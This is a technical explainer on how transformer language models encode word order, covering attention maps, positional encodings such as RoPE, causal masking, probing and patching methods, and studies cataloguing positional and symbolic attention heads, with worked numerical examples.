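# What attention patterns show about how transformer language models use word order

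## How a transformer registers word order, and what attention maps, probes and interventions measure

A transformer language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next word in a text, or to a word that someone has blanked out. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel to mix information between these vectors. For every token, a head computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 and determine how much each token contributes to the mix. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced this architecture in *Attention Is All You Need*. In an appendix, they printed some of the weights and remarked that many heads seemed to follow the structure of the sentence.

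An attention map is the table of all the weights of one head on one input. Some maps show a regular pattern, such as each token giving most of its weight to the token just before it, and researchers have used such maps as evidence that a model handles word order. For instance, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, used attention maps alongside other tests to find out what models trained on shuffled sentences retain of the original order. What a map can establish depends on how word order enters the model.

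### One attention head, worked by hand

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three words in a different order. The recurrent networks that came before transformers processed words one at a time, so word order set the order of computation. A transformer processes all the words at once, so it needs another source of information about word order to distinguish the two sentences.

In each head, learned matrices turn every token's vector into three new ones: a query, a key and a value vector. The head scores a pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. It then converts the scores into weights and uses the weights to average the value vectors. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the formula is

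Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here dₖ is the number of entries in a key vector. Vaswani and colleagues divided by its square root because dot products of vectors with many entries can grow large, which they suspected would hamper training. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum for its row, so every row adds up to 1.

In this example, where all the numbers are invented, a head with keys of length 4 gives the token "bites" the query (2, 0, 1, 0).

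| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by √4 | Attention weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| bites | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| man | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The head's output for "bites" is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (0.755, 0.335). The three weights make up one row of the attention map, and the queries of "dog" and "man" would produce the other two rows.

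Offset is the position of the attended token minus the position of the attending one, so in "dog bites man" the word "dog" is at offset −1 from "bites". The calculation did not use position, although this row alone could suggest that the head attends to the previous word. In "man bites dog", the query for "bites" and the three keys are the same as before. "Dog" again receives a weight of 0.665, now at offset +1, and the output for "bites" is again (0.755, 0.335), so the head does not distinguish the two sentences.

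### Why an encoder without positions has only a bag of words

The same thing happens with any numbers and any sentence. Let X hold the token vectors as rows, and let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders rows. Reordering the input turns X into PX, and so turns Q, K and V into PQ, PK and PV. The scores become PQKᵀPᵀ, which is the old table with its rows and columns reordered in the same way. Softmax works row by row, so the weights A become PAPᵀ. Multiplying by the values gives PAPᵀPV, and since PᵀP is the identity, this equals PAV, which is the old output reordered. Mathematicians call this property permutation equivariance.

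Later layers do not recover the lost word order, because the feed-forward networks between the attention layers process each position separately and identically. Reordering the input words therefore only reorders the stack's output vectors in the same way. Each word's final vector depends on which other words are in the sentence, not on their positions.

An encoder is a transformer, such as BERT, in which every token can attend to every other. Without position information, it can't register word order, and Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, describe such a model as a bag of words. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained an encoder without positions to fill in blanked-out words. Its perplexity (roughly, the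 number of equally likely words left to choose among) was 147, compared with about 4 with positions.

### Three ways for order to get in

The oldest way to give a transformer word order is to add a vector for the position to the vector for the word. "Dog" then enters the model as dog + p₁ when it is the first word and as dog + p₃ when it is the third. Vaswani and colleagues built the position vectors from sine and cosine waves of different lengths, and found that vectors learned in training worked almost equally well. BERT and GPT-3 use learned vectors, so they have none for positions beyond the longest text they were trained on.

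How an added position vector can steer attention is easiest to follow by multiplying out the score. Write x for a word vector, p for a position vector, and M for the product of the query and key matrices. Leaving out the division by √dₖ, the score between tokens i and j in the first layer is

(xᵢ + pᵢ) M (xⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ = xᵢMxⱼᵀ + xᵢMpⱼᵀ + pᵢMxⱼᵀ + pᵢMpⱼᵀ

The first term depends only on the two words, the last depends only on the two positions, and the middle terms mix words and positions. If training makes the last term much larger than the rest, the head becomes positional, meaning its attention weights depend on position or offset regardless of the words. If the first term dominates, the head behaves like the one in the table, even though its input now contains positions.

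Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed, adds nothing to the word vectors. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and on the angle between them, so turning both by the same amount changes nothing and only the difference in position matters. With R for one step of rotation,

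(Rⁱq) · (Rʲk) = q · (Rʲ⁻ⁱk)

and j − i is the offset. The pairs turn at different speeds, in the standard setting from 1 radian per token down to about a ten-thousandth of a radian.

In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) show how a head can use this. If all keys are the same arrow and every query is that arrow turned back by one step, query and key line up exactly at offset −1. For a pair that turns 1 radian per token, the match is 1 at offset −1, about 0.54 at offsets 0 and −2, and −0.42 at offset −3. Multiplying these values by 10 and applying softmax makes the fourth token in a text give 98% of its weight to the third, whatever the two words are. With this pair alone, the pattern would nearly repeat every six tokens, because a full turn is 6.28 radians, but pairs that turn at other speeds distinguish these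 positions. Barbero and colleagues also prove that a head without position encoding cannot produce this pattern reliably. Their counterexample is a text with repeated tokens, whose identical keys get identical weights.

The third way a transformer can register word order is through a causal mask, which requires no position encoding. Decoders, the GPT-like models that predict the next word, use this mask to let each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The head sets every score for a later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Applying the mask to the head in the table leaves the queries, keys and values unchanged, but the output for "bites" now differs between the two sentences. In "dog bites man", "bites" divides its weight between "dog" (0.731) and itself (0.269), and the output is (0.731, 0.269). In "man bites dog", it divides its weight between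 "man" (0.269) and itself (0.731), and the output is (0.269, 1.000).

Without position encodings, a single masked layer cannot give a word information about the order of the words before it. If we add a fourth word, "daily", to both sentences, it attends to the same set of words in the first layer and gets the same output. The order first affects the output for "daily" in the second layer, because by then the vector for "bites" differs between the sentences.

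The causal mask can also provide information about a token's absolute position. If a head attends equally to all the tokens available to it, and only a special start token has a nonzero value vector, the head's output at position t is proportional to 1/t. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that the first layer of a decoder without position encodings can recover absolute position, and Haviv and colleagues conjecture that trained models do so by estimating how many tokens came before.

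This also affects models with RoPE, which most current open models use. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, point out that attention weights depend on absolute position even if every score depends only on offset. A weight is a score's exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available tokens, and that sum has more terms later in the text. The effect is strongest in the first few tokens and fades quickly. When they removed the mask from three trained models, between 9% and 35% of the trace of absolute position in attention remained, which they attribute to the token vectors. Attention maps need some caution at the early tokens, because the second token of a text can attend only to itself and the first token, so a head that weights all available tokens equally gives half its weight there to the previous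 one.

### Readable, directing attention, changing the output

"The model uses word order" can mean that someone could read a token's position from the model's vectors, that position directs a head's attention, or that reordering the words changes the output. Writers often switch between these meanings, but the evidence for each comes from a different kind of experiment.

Researchers train probes to test whether a model's vectors contain information about position. They freeze the model, run many sentences through it, and collect the vectors from one layer. They then train a small classifier or regression on these vectors to predict, say, each token's position or which of two words came first, and test it on held-out sentences. If the probe does better than chance, the vectors contain the information, but later parts of the model may not use it. Success in the early layers is unsurprising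 when the model adds position vectors at the input. A probe can also succeed when the model cannot be using the information. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that position is readable even from a causal transformer with random, untrained weights.

An attention map can help to settle whether position directs attention, though seldom from one sentence. In the row for "bites", the large weight was on the previous word, "dog", and it moved with "dog" when "dog" and "man" changed places. If the weight had stayed at offset −1, position would have been the better explanation. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) bases a formal definition on this kind of swap.

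Even a well-tested map shows only the attention weights, but a head's output also depends on the value vectors. How much this matters for word order depends on the model's design. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the original transformer the added position vector also goes into the value vectors, so a head whose weights ignore position can still pass position on. RoPE rotates only queries and keys, so any positional effect of RoPE itself must pass through the weights, where a map can show it.

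The claim about the output can be tested by changing the word order and comparing the results. Haviv and colleagues did this with a decoder that had no position encodings. When they shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen token, the model's average loss on that token, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose from about 4 to about 11. Such a behavioural test uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it can show that order matters to the prediction but not which heads are responsible.

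Researchers intervene on a model by changing something inside it and measuring how the output changes. An ablation removes a component or replaces its output with a neutral value. Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model continues "Dog bites man. The one who got hurt was the" with "man", and continues the reversed version with "dog". A researcher could save one head's output at "bites" during the reversed run and insert it at the same place in the original run. If the probability of "dog" then rises, that head's output carries information about word order that the answer depends on. If it doesn't change, the head may be irrelevant to this question, or other heads may carry the same information.

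Attention maps and interventions can give different results without either being wrong. The masked head above computes its scores from the words alone, so no test for positional attention would detect it, but its output for "bites" differs between the two sentences. Conversely, a head may attend to the previous token in every sentence while the model sorts texts by topic, a task in which "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same correct answer.

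The gap matters most when someone offers an attention map as an explanation of what a model did. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls it dangerous to confuse the two. A neat diagonal line in a map, showing each word attending to its neighbour, is highly plausible as an explanation. Its faithfulness is harder to check, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers have to use indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models.

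## Finding positional heads in attention maps

Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 1,024 attention heads, and each head produces a new map for every text. Nobody can read them all, so researchers reduce each head to a few numbers, averaged over a sample of text, and call the head positional if a number passes a threshold. Researchers use several such measures, and a head can be positional by one but not another.

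### From a map to a number

The simplest method is to record, for each token, the offset of the token that receives its largest attention weight. Ravishankar and colleagues did this on 100 sentences from the Book Corpus and plotted how often each offset occurred in each layer. In such an offset histogram, a tall bar at −1 means that tokens often give their largest weight to the previous token.

The margin may be very small, though. The table shows three invented rows for the fourth token of a text in a decoder, where that token can attend to itself and the three tokens before it.

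| Row | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | Offset of the maximum | Attention distance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost even | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 | −1 | 1.48 | 1.386 |
| Sharp | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.02 | −1 | 1.04 | 0.293 |
| Split | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.693 |

The first two rows each count as one hit for offset −1. A head that produced the first row at every position would look like a perfect previous-token head in the histogram, even though its output would be close to a plain average of all four value vectors.

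Adding up the weights instead of the wins avoids this. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) sets the position of the attending token to zero and draws, for each head, the amount of attention at every position around it. Three heads in BERT's layer 2 turn out to give almost nothing to later tokens, a lopsidedness that a single favourite offset would not reveal. To get one number for the previous token, we can average the weight at offset −1 over a text of N tokens:

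mean weight at −1 = (A₂,₁ + A₃,₂ + … + A_N,N₋₁) / (N − 1)

Here A₃,₂ is the weight that the third token gives to the second. The almost even head now scores 0.26 and the sharp one 0.94.

A head's average attention weight at an offset doesn't show how consistently it attends there. A head that always gives the previous token a weight of 0.1 has the same average as one that gives it a weight of 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. *WavePrune* (2026) uses a stricter definition that counts tokens. A head qualifies at an offset if the weight there is at least 1 − ε for at least a share 1 − η of the tokens. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a previous-token head would have to give the previous token a weight of at least 0.9 in at least 95% of cases, so both heads above would fail.

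Vig and Belinkov (2019) applied the measures in the last two columns of the table to GPT-2 in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*. Attention distance is the average number of tokens between the attending and the attended token, weighted by attention. It can mislead, because the split row has a distance of about one token but puts no weight on the previous token. Entropy is the sum of −a ln a over the weights a in a row. It is 0 when one token gets all the weight and ln 4, or 1.386, when four tokens share it equally. High entropy identifies the almost even head, but entropy ignores where the weight goes, so a head that always picks out the rarest word can score as low as a previous-token head.

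The results also depend on which tokens the researchers leave out. Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of GPT-2's attention went to the first token of the sentence, an attention sink, and they excluded it as uninformative. Excluding a token can change a head's percentages a lot. If a head gives 0.90 to the first token, 0.08 to the previous one and 0.02 to the rest, the previous token has 8% of all the attention but 80% of what remains. For the entropy measure, Vig and Belinkov therefore skipped tokens that gave more than 90% to the first token. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes that many studies drop BERT's special tokens, such as the separator between two texts. These differences make percentages hard to compare across studies.

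### The catalogues of 2019

Much of the vocabulary researchers still use for positional heads comes from three 2019 studies. In one of them, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues studied machine translation from English into Russian, German and French. They examined the 48 heads in the encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice this position was −1 or +1, meaning the previous or next token.

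The almost even head would meet the 90% criterion, but Voita and colleagues also measured each head's "confidence", the average of its largest weight, excluding the end-of-sentence token. Confidence was above 0.8 for every positional head in all three language pairs. The largest weight can miss the favoured offset in at most a tenth of cases, and no weight exceeds 1, so misses can add at most 0.1 to that average. The mean weight at the favoured offset must therefore have been at least 0.7, so these heads did concentrate on a neighbour. To a large extent, they were also the heads that contributed most to the prediction, according to a method that traces the output back through the network. The study then tested this by pruning heads.

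In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) averaged each head's attention weights over 1,000 stretches of Wikipedia text, each up to 128 tokens long. They used the smaller standard version of BERT, which has 144 heads. Four heads gave more than half their attention to the previous token on average, and five gave more than half to the next one. With 128 tokens, an even spread would give each token less than 1%. Most of these nine heads were in the lower half of the network, though two of the previous-token heads were in layers 7 and 8 of 12. Some other heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no word got more than about 10%.

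Both studies also looked for heads that follow grammar, which are hard to distinguish from positional heads because grammatically related words are often neighbours. Clark and colleagues compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at one fixed offset. One head linked nouns to their determiners ("the", "a") with 94.3% accuracy, while the best fixed offset reached 51.7%, so the head must respond to more than distance. For nouns that modify other nouns, as in "stone wall", the best head scored 70.4% and the rule "pick the next word" scored 70.2%, so that head's attention map could be read as evidence for either grammar or position. Voita and colleagues had the same difficulty with adjectives. In one test, the best head found a noun's adjective 74% of the time, compared with 72% for the most common offset.

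Vig and Belinkov wanted to separate heads that respond to content from heads that respond to position, so they measured how much a head's attention map changes from sentence to sentence. For each pair of positions, such as the fifth token attending to the third, they compared the weight in each sentence with the head's average weight for that pair. The resulting score, attention variability, is 0 if the head produces the same map for every sentence. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (counting layers and heads from zero) scored 0.004, the lowest of all 144 heads, and gave most of its attention to the previous token. The same head also agreed most with grammar, with 42% of its attention connecting grammatically related words. This is because 42% of adjacent tokens in their Wikipedia sentences are related in this way, so any head that always attends to the previous token gets this score.

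Their results by layer only partly support the common summary that lower layers handle position. Many heads in the first layers did have low variability. Attention distance was greatest in the deepest layers and shortest in layers 2 to 4. Layers 0 and 1 had longer distances than layers 2 to 4, apparently because many of their heads spread attention over the whole sentence. Heads within one layer also differed widely. Head 1 in layer 5 had the longest average distance of all, 14.2 tokens, and one of the lowest entropies, because it focused on single words in repeated phrases, a pattern mostly unrelated to any fixed offset.

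A head that attends by position still passes on information about the words it attends to. In *EXBERT*, Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) presented a tool that takes a head's output for one token and searches an annotated book for the tokens with the most similar outputs. They tried it on a BERT head that attends to the next word, starting from the word "of" and searching *The Wizard of Oz*. In all 50 of the closest matches, the head again attended to the next word. The matches also tended to be prepositions, often followed by a possessive such as "his" or "her". The output therefore carried lexical and grammatical information, even though the weights seemed to depend on position alone. This is expected, because a weight near 1 on the next word passes on nearly all of that word's value vector. The 50 matches are weaker evidence of the head's regularity than a random sample of tokens would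 be, because the search selected them for their similarity to the first case.

*How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) criticizes earlier work for using simple rules or human judgement to sort heads into diagonal, vertical and even patterns, which it calls error-prone. It proposes an algorithm that groups similar heads automatically. This removes the hand-set threshold, but someone still has to decide what each group means.

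### Diagonal lines in models with RoPE

Most of the 2019 work was on models that add position vectors to the word vectors, but positional heads are also easy to find in current models that use RoPE. When every token attends to the token at the same offset from itself, the large weights form a line parallel to the map's main diagonal, which researchers call a slash pattern.

Barbero and colleagues looked for the source of such lines in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google with 16 heads per layer. A pair of numbers that RoPE rotates can affect the score much only if it is large in both the query and the key, so they measured the average length of each pair over ten Shakespeare quotations. Gemma mostly used the slow pairs, which barely turn between nearby tokens and so can match words almost regardless of distance. It used the fast pairs mainly in the first and last layers. Heads 5 and 8 in the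 first layer stood out for using them. Every token in head 5 attended to itself, and head 8 was a previous-token head. Barbero and colleagues describe heavy use of the fastest pairs as a remarkably consistent sign of a positional head, and they report similar results for Llama 3.1 8B.

They also dispute the common belief that RoPE makes attention fade with distance. They prove that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes the weight largest at exactly that distance, and that with random queries and keys the expected score is the same at every distance. If this is right, a head with a strong line at offset −1 learned that pattern, because RoPE alone would not have produced it. Urrutia and colleagues tested small trained models and found that heads could do well on positional tasks only if they had access to relatively fast pairs.

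The most detailed account so far is *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026), which studied Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers ran 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each through the models and left out the first four positions because early tokens attract so much attention. They then listed every head with a mean attention weight of at least 0.1 at some offset from 0 to −4. At offset −1, they listed 39 of Gemma's 448 heads, 50 of Llama's 1,024 and 86 of Qwen's 784.

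A threshold of 0.1 is well above the roughly 0.001 that an even spread would give in prompts of this length, but below the 0.5 that Clark and colleagues used. Only one of Gemma's 39 heads would meet the 0.5 threshold, with a mean weight of 0.904, and the next highest has 0.364. Two of Llama's 50 heads would meet it. Some heads on the list are also not strictly previous-token heads. Head 1 in Gemma's first layer qualifies at offsets −1, −2, −3 and −4, so it attends to a short stretch of recent text.

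Cheng and colleagues then tested whether the lines depend on the text's content. They replaced the prompts with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Most heads kept at least half of their score, and many scored higher than before. The table lists some of the strongest heads at offset −1, with layers and heads counted from zero. The last two columns give results from a further experiment, in which they stopped about a tenth of the pairs from rotating, chosen from either the fastest third or the slowest third.

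| Model | Layer, head | Ordinary text | Random tokens | Without some fast pairs | Without some slow pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0, 7 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 0.043 | 0.902 |
| Gemma 7B | 19, 13 | 0.364 | 0.741 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0, 2 | 0.560 | 0.656 | 0.114 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14, 26 | 0.516 | 0.701 | 0.077 | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21, 15 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 0.114 | 0.693 |
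| Qwen2.5 7B | 0, 6 | 0.655 | 0.572 | 0.120 | 0.647 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude from the random-token results that the pattern is intrinsic to the model and has nothing to do with the meaning of the prompt. That seems fair for Gemma's head 7 in layer 0, but it is too strong for head 13 in layer 19, whose weight on the previous token doubled when random tokens replaced ordinary text. Presumably something in ordinary text, either its words or the contexts they form, draws this head's attention away from the previous token.

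Cheng and colleagues' explanation starts from the queries and keys before RoPE rotates them. In an idealised previous-token head, these do not depend on the word, and the study measured how close real heads come to this. In Gemma's layer 0, head 7, a single direction accounts for 89% of the total squared length of the queries and 94% of that of the keys, compared with only 34% for the token vectors that go into the head. The head's learned matrices evidently discard most of what distinguishes one word from another. They can do this in the first layers of Gemma and Llama because all token vectors share a component, which the matrices pick out. Qwen gets a similar result by adding the same large vector to every query or key.

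Once the queries and keys are nearly constant, the score between tokens i and j depends only on their distance. It becomes a sum of waves, one for each pair ℓ:

score(i, j) ≈ Σ A_ℓ cos(θ_ℓ(i − j) + φ_ℓ)

θ_ℓ is the pair's speed of rotation, A_ℓ is the size of its contribution and φ_ℓ is a shift that comes from the angle between query and key. A slash appears at the offset where the crests of the waves coincide. The fast pairs matter most because a slow wave is almost flat over a few tokens and cannot favour one neighbour over the next. The experiment with the stopped pairs fits this well for five of the six heads in the table, whose lines nearly vanish without some fast pairs and hardly change without some slow ones. It does not fit Gemma's head 13 in layer 19, which lost the same amount whichever pairs they stopped, including pairs of medium speed. Another Gemma head, in layer 13, behaved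 in the same way.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, produces a previous-token head in a simplified two-layer transformer if the token vectors share a common component and the waves add up to a sharp peak. Such a head is useful in the proof's task because the model must connect each answer with the question just before it. The proof does not show that large models learn their previous-token heads for the same reason.

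The account is less well supported at long range. In Llama and Qwen, Cheng and colleagues found faint lines at offsets between −500 and −5,000, such as one at −937 in Qwen's first layer. To detect them, they had to lower the threshold to 0.001, only about two to five times what evenly spread attention would give at those distances. They note that almost every head would pass this lower threshold at offsets closer than −10. They attribute this to the tendency of language to relate nearby words, but a head with perfectly even attention would also pass there.

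### What a catalogue of heads establishes

Each entry in these catalogues records how much attention weight a head gave to a particular offset on a particular sample of text, with certain tokens left out. For the strongest heads, the pattern is reliable. Barbero and colleagues singled out two heads in Gemma's first layer using a handful of Shakespeare quotations. If Barbero and colleagues number heads from one, these are the same two heads that top the lists of Cheng and colleagues at offsets 0 and −1, on quite different text.

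Absence from the catalogue is weaker evidence than presence, because a missing head may still use word order. Barbero and colleagues describe a Gemma head that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, as when "m" follows the apostrophe in "I'm", and otherwise attends to the first token. This head uses word order, because an apostrophe two tokens back has no effect. But apostrophes are rare, so in most texts its mean weight at offset −1 would be tiny, and its largest weight would most often fall on the first token.

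A line on an attention map also doesn't show how the head produces it. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) compared previous-token heads in seven models by analysing the matrix that turns a pair of token vectors into a score. In the three models with RoPE, the matrices of the strongest previous-token heads rotated vectors more than those of most other heads in the same model. In the four models with learned position vectors or with ALiBi, which builds distance into the scores, they rotated vectors less than most. Li explains that a head in GPT-2 can match neighbouring position vectors much as it would match related words, whereas RoPE has to work through rotation. The sample is small and includes only one ALiBi model, but the two groups did not overlap.

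Attention maps of text in its normal order can't establish whether position causes a pattern, because neighbouring words are also related in many other ways. That requires a test with reordered tokens, like the one *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) uses for its scores.

The catalogue also doesn't show what the heads are for. Some of the clearest lines in Gemma's attention maps come from heads in which every token attends to itself. In three of these heads, the mean weight is 1.000. Each token's vector already passes from layer to layer along a direct path, so it is unclear what such a head adds. Barbero and colleagues left the question open and suggested that the pattern might be "a training 'bug'".

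## Testing whether a head follows position or content

In "dog bites man", the word before "man" is also the verb. Suppose that at "man", a decoder head gives 0.1 of its attention to "dog", 0.7 to "bites" and 0.2 to "man" itself. The head may attend to the previous word or to verbs. English usually puts the verb before its object, so both explanations fit most sentences.

Swapping the first two words of "dog bites man" tests whether a head follows position or content. In "bites dog man", a head that follows position still produces the weights (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), so the 0.7 is now on "dog". A head that follows content produces (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), because the 0.7 stays on "bites".

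A cruder test is to run the head on random tokens, as Cheng and colleagues did with their slash patterns. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* does the same for a small two-layer model, averaging one head's attention map over 500 batches. If the line at offset −1 remains, it can't be caused by the kind of word that usually appears there. If the line disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because random text removes grammar, meaning and familiar phrases at once.

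### Positional and symbolic behaviour

In November 2025, Urrutia and colleagues used the swap to define positional and symbolic behavior in a head. Their definition uses the scores that the head computes before softmax when the last token of a text attends. L(k, j) is the score that the k-th token's vector would get if it were at position j. In the actual text, every token is at its own position, so the head uses only L(1, 1), L(2, 2) and so on. The head acts positionally on this text if L(k, j) depends only on the position j, and symbolically if it depends only on the token k.

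The definition applies to a head on one input and at one attending token, so the same head can act positionally on one text and symbolically on another. A head without position encoding acts symbolically on every input. A RoPE head acts positionally whenever all the keys are equal, which is the idealised case behind slash patterns.

The table shows three invented heads. On "dog bites man", each head gives a score of 0 to "dog" in first place, 1.95 to "bites" in second and 0.69 to "man" in third, which produces the weights (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). The heads differ only in what they do after the swap.

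| Head | "Bites" in first place | "Dog" in second place | Weights after the swap | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 0 | 1.95 | (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) | 1 | 0.28 |
| Symbolic | 1.95 | 0 | (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.28 | 1 |
| Half and half | 0.97 | 0.97 | (0.363, 0.363, 0.274) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Can a head be both? If L(k, j) depends only on j and also only on k, it must be the same number everywhere, and all the earlier tokens get equal weight. Urrutia and colleagues prove that this also holds approximately:

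variance of the actual scores ≤ D_pos + D_sym

D_pos is the average squared change in a score when a different token fills the same position, and D_sym is the average squared change when the same token moves to a different position. Both averages cover all reorderings of the earlier tokens. A head that is both nearly positional and nearly symbolic has small values of both, so its scores can vary only slightly and its attention is close to uniform.

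The proof compares the actual scores, L(j, j) and L(k, k), of two earlier positions j and k picked at random. The difference splits into a step from L(j, j) to L(k, j), which changes only the token, and a step from L(k, j) to L(k, k), which changes only the position. The square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares, and the variance is half the average squared difference between two random draws, so the factor of 2 cancels the half. The half-and-half head in the table meets the bound exactly. Its scores have a variance of 0.95, and D_pos and D_sym are 0.47 each.

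The theorem excludes the score each token gives itself. A head is therefore both positional and symbolic if every token attends almost entirely to itself and splits its remaining attention evenly among the other tokens, even though this attention is far from uniform.

### Swapping sentences in a prompt

Urrutia and colleagues measured real heads in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model a list of 256 facts, such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person and the opening words of the answer. For each fact, they averaged the attention that the prompt's final token gave to the fact's tokens. They then swapped pairs of facts, chosen from nine spread evenly through the list, and compared the average attention to those two facts before and after each swap.

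Both scores use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two pairs of numbers are in the same proportion. The positional score compares the weights after the swap with the weights before it, in the same order. The symbolic score compares them with the old weights in reverse order. For the positional head in the table, the pair is (0.1, 0.7) both before and after, so the positional score is 1. The symbolic score compares (0.1, 0.7) with (0.7, 0.1) and comes to 0.14 / 0.50 = 0.28. Swaps between blocks with very different weights count for more in the average, because a swap between blocks with equal weights would give the same value for both scores.

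The half-and-half head gets 0.80 on both scores, so two fairly high scores don't always indicate uniform attention. Cosine similarity also ignores size, so if both weights fell to a tenth of their old values because the attention went elsewhere, the positional score would still be 1. The swaps also leave the token just before the final one unchanged, because it belongs to the opening of the answer. A strict previous-token head puts almost no weight on the 256 facts, so its scores depend on the little it does put there. The test measures whether a head prefers certain facts or certain regions of a long prompt.

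On this measure, the early layers of Gemma 2 tended to have high positional scores and the late layers high symbolic ones. Across all 208 heads, the two scores were negatively correlated. Symbolic behaviour predominated when the question concerned the first fact in the list, but gradually gave way to positional behaviour as the relevant fact moved towards the end. Urrutia and colleagues repeated the analysis on two Llama 3.2 models and two Qwen 2 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

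They also split each head into its RoPE pairs and treated each pair as a separate small head. The slowest pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. The slow pairs behave this way partly because they rotate so slowly. Over the prompt's roughly 1,500 tokens, Gemma's slowest pair turns by only about 0.15 radians, so it gives a token nearly the same score at any position.

The fastest pairs often scored high on both measures, which Urrutia and colleagues interpret as uniform attention. This seems to conflict with Barbero and colleagues' finding that the clearest positional heads use the fastest pairs heavily. Li also found that the rotary signal of previous-token heads in a Llama model is concentrated in the fast pairs. Averaging over blocks probably explains the difference. A pair that turns 1 radian per token completes almost a full turn within a six-token sentence,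 so averaging over the sentence removes the peak that would single out one neighbour.

### Heads with a single frequency

The link between frequency and behaviour in a trained model is a correlation. To test it, Urrutia and colleagues trained tiny models with one layer, one head and one RoPE pair, and set the frequency of that pair themselves. The models learned two tasks on sequences of 32 tokens plus a query. In the index task, the query is a number and the answer is the symbol at that position. In the retrieval task, the query is a symbol and the answer is the number attached to it, wherever the symbol appears in the sequence.

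A purely symbolic head can't solve the index task, because reordering the earlier tokens changes which symbol is at the requested position but doesn't change the head's output. If the rest of the model only passes on the head's output, a purely positional head fails at retrieval, because reordering the tokens changes its output but not the correct answer.

The rotation speeds ranged from zero to about 0.19 radians per token, which is one full turn over the whole sequence. The head failed the index task when rotation was slow and the retrieval task when it was fast. RoPE's fastest pair rotates much faster than any of these settings, at 1 radian per token. Staying below a full turn makes sense for a head with one pair, because beyond that two positions can get the same score.

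Accuracy on the index task was worst for answers in the middle of the sequence when the rotation was too slow, while accuracy on retrieval was best for answers in the middle when the rotation was too fast.

A further task needed both abilities. The query symbol occurred twice, and the model had to return the number attached to its last occurrence. A head with one pair could not learn this. A head with one pair that didn't rotate and another that rotated slowly could, as long as the second was not too fast. In the solution that Urrutia and colleagues construct by hand, the score is a sum:

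score = match between the symbols + cos(θ × distance)

The first term selects the two occurrences and the second gives more weight to the nearer one. The head as a whole is neither positional nor symbolic by the definition, although its first term is symbolic and its second is positional.

### How the two kinds develop in training

A follow-up from May 2026, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, tracked the two scores while a model learned. The model was a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained on 17-token sequences where reaching the answer takes one to four steps. In the number task, each number shows how many places to go back. In "k m p 2 1", the final 1 leads to the 2, and the 2 leads to "m". In the letter task, the second letter of a pair matches the first letter of the next pair to visit. In "a4 b3 ca fc", the final pair leads to "ca" and then to "a4".

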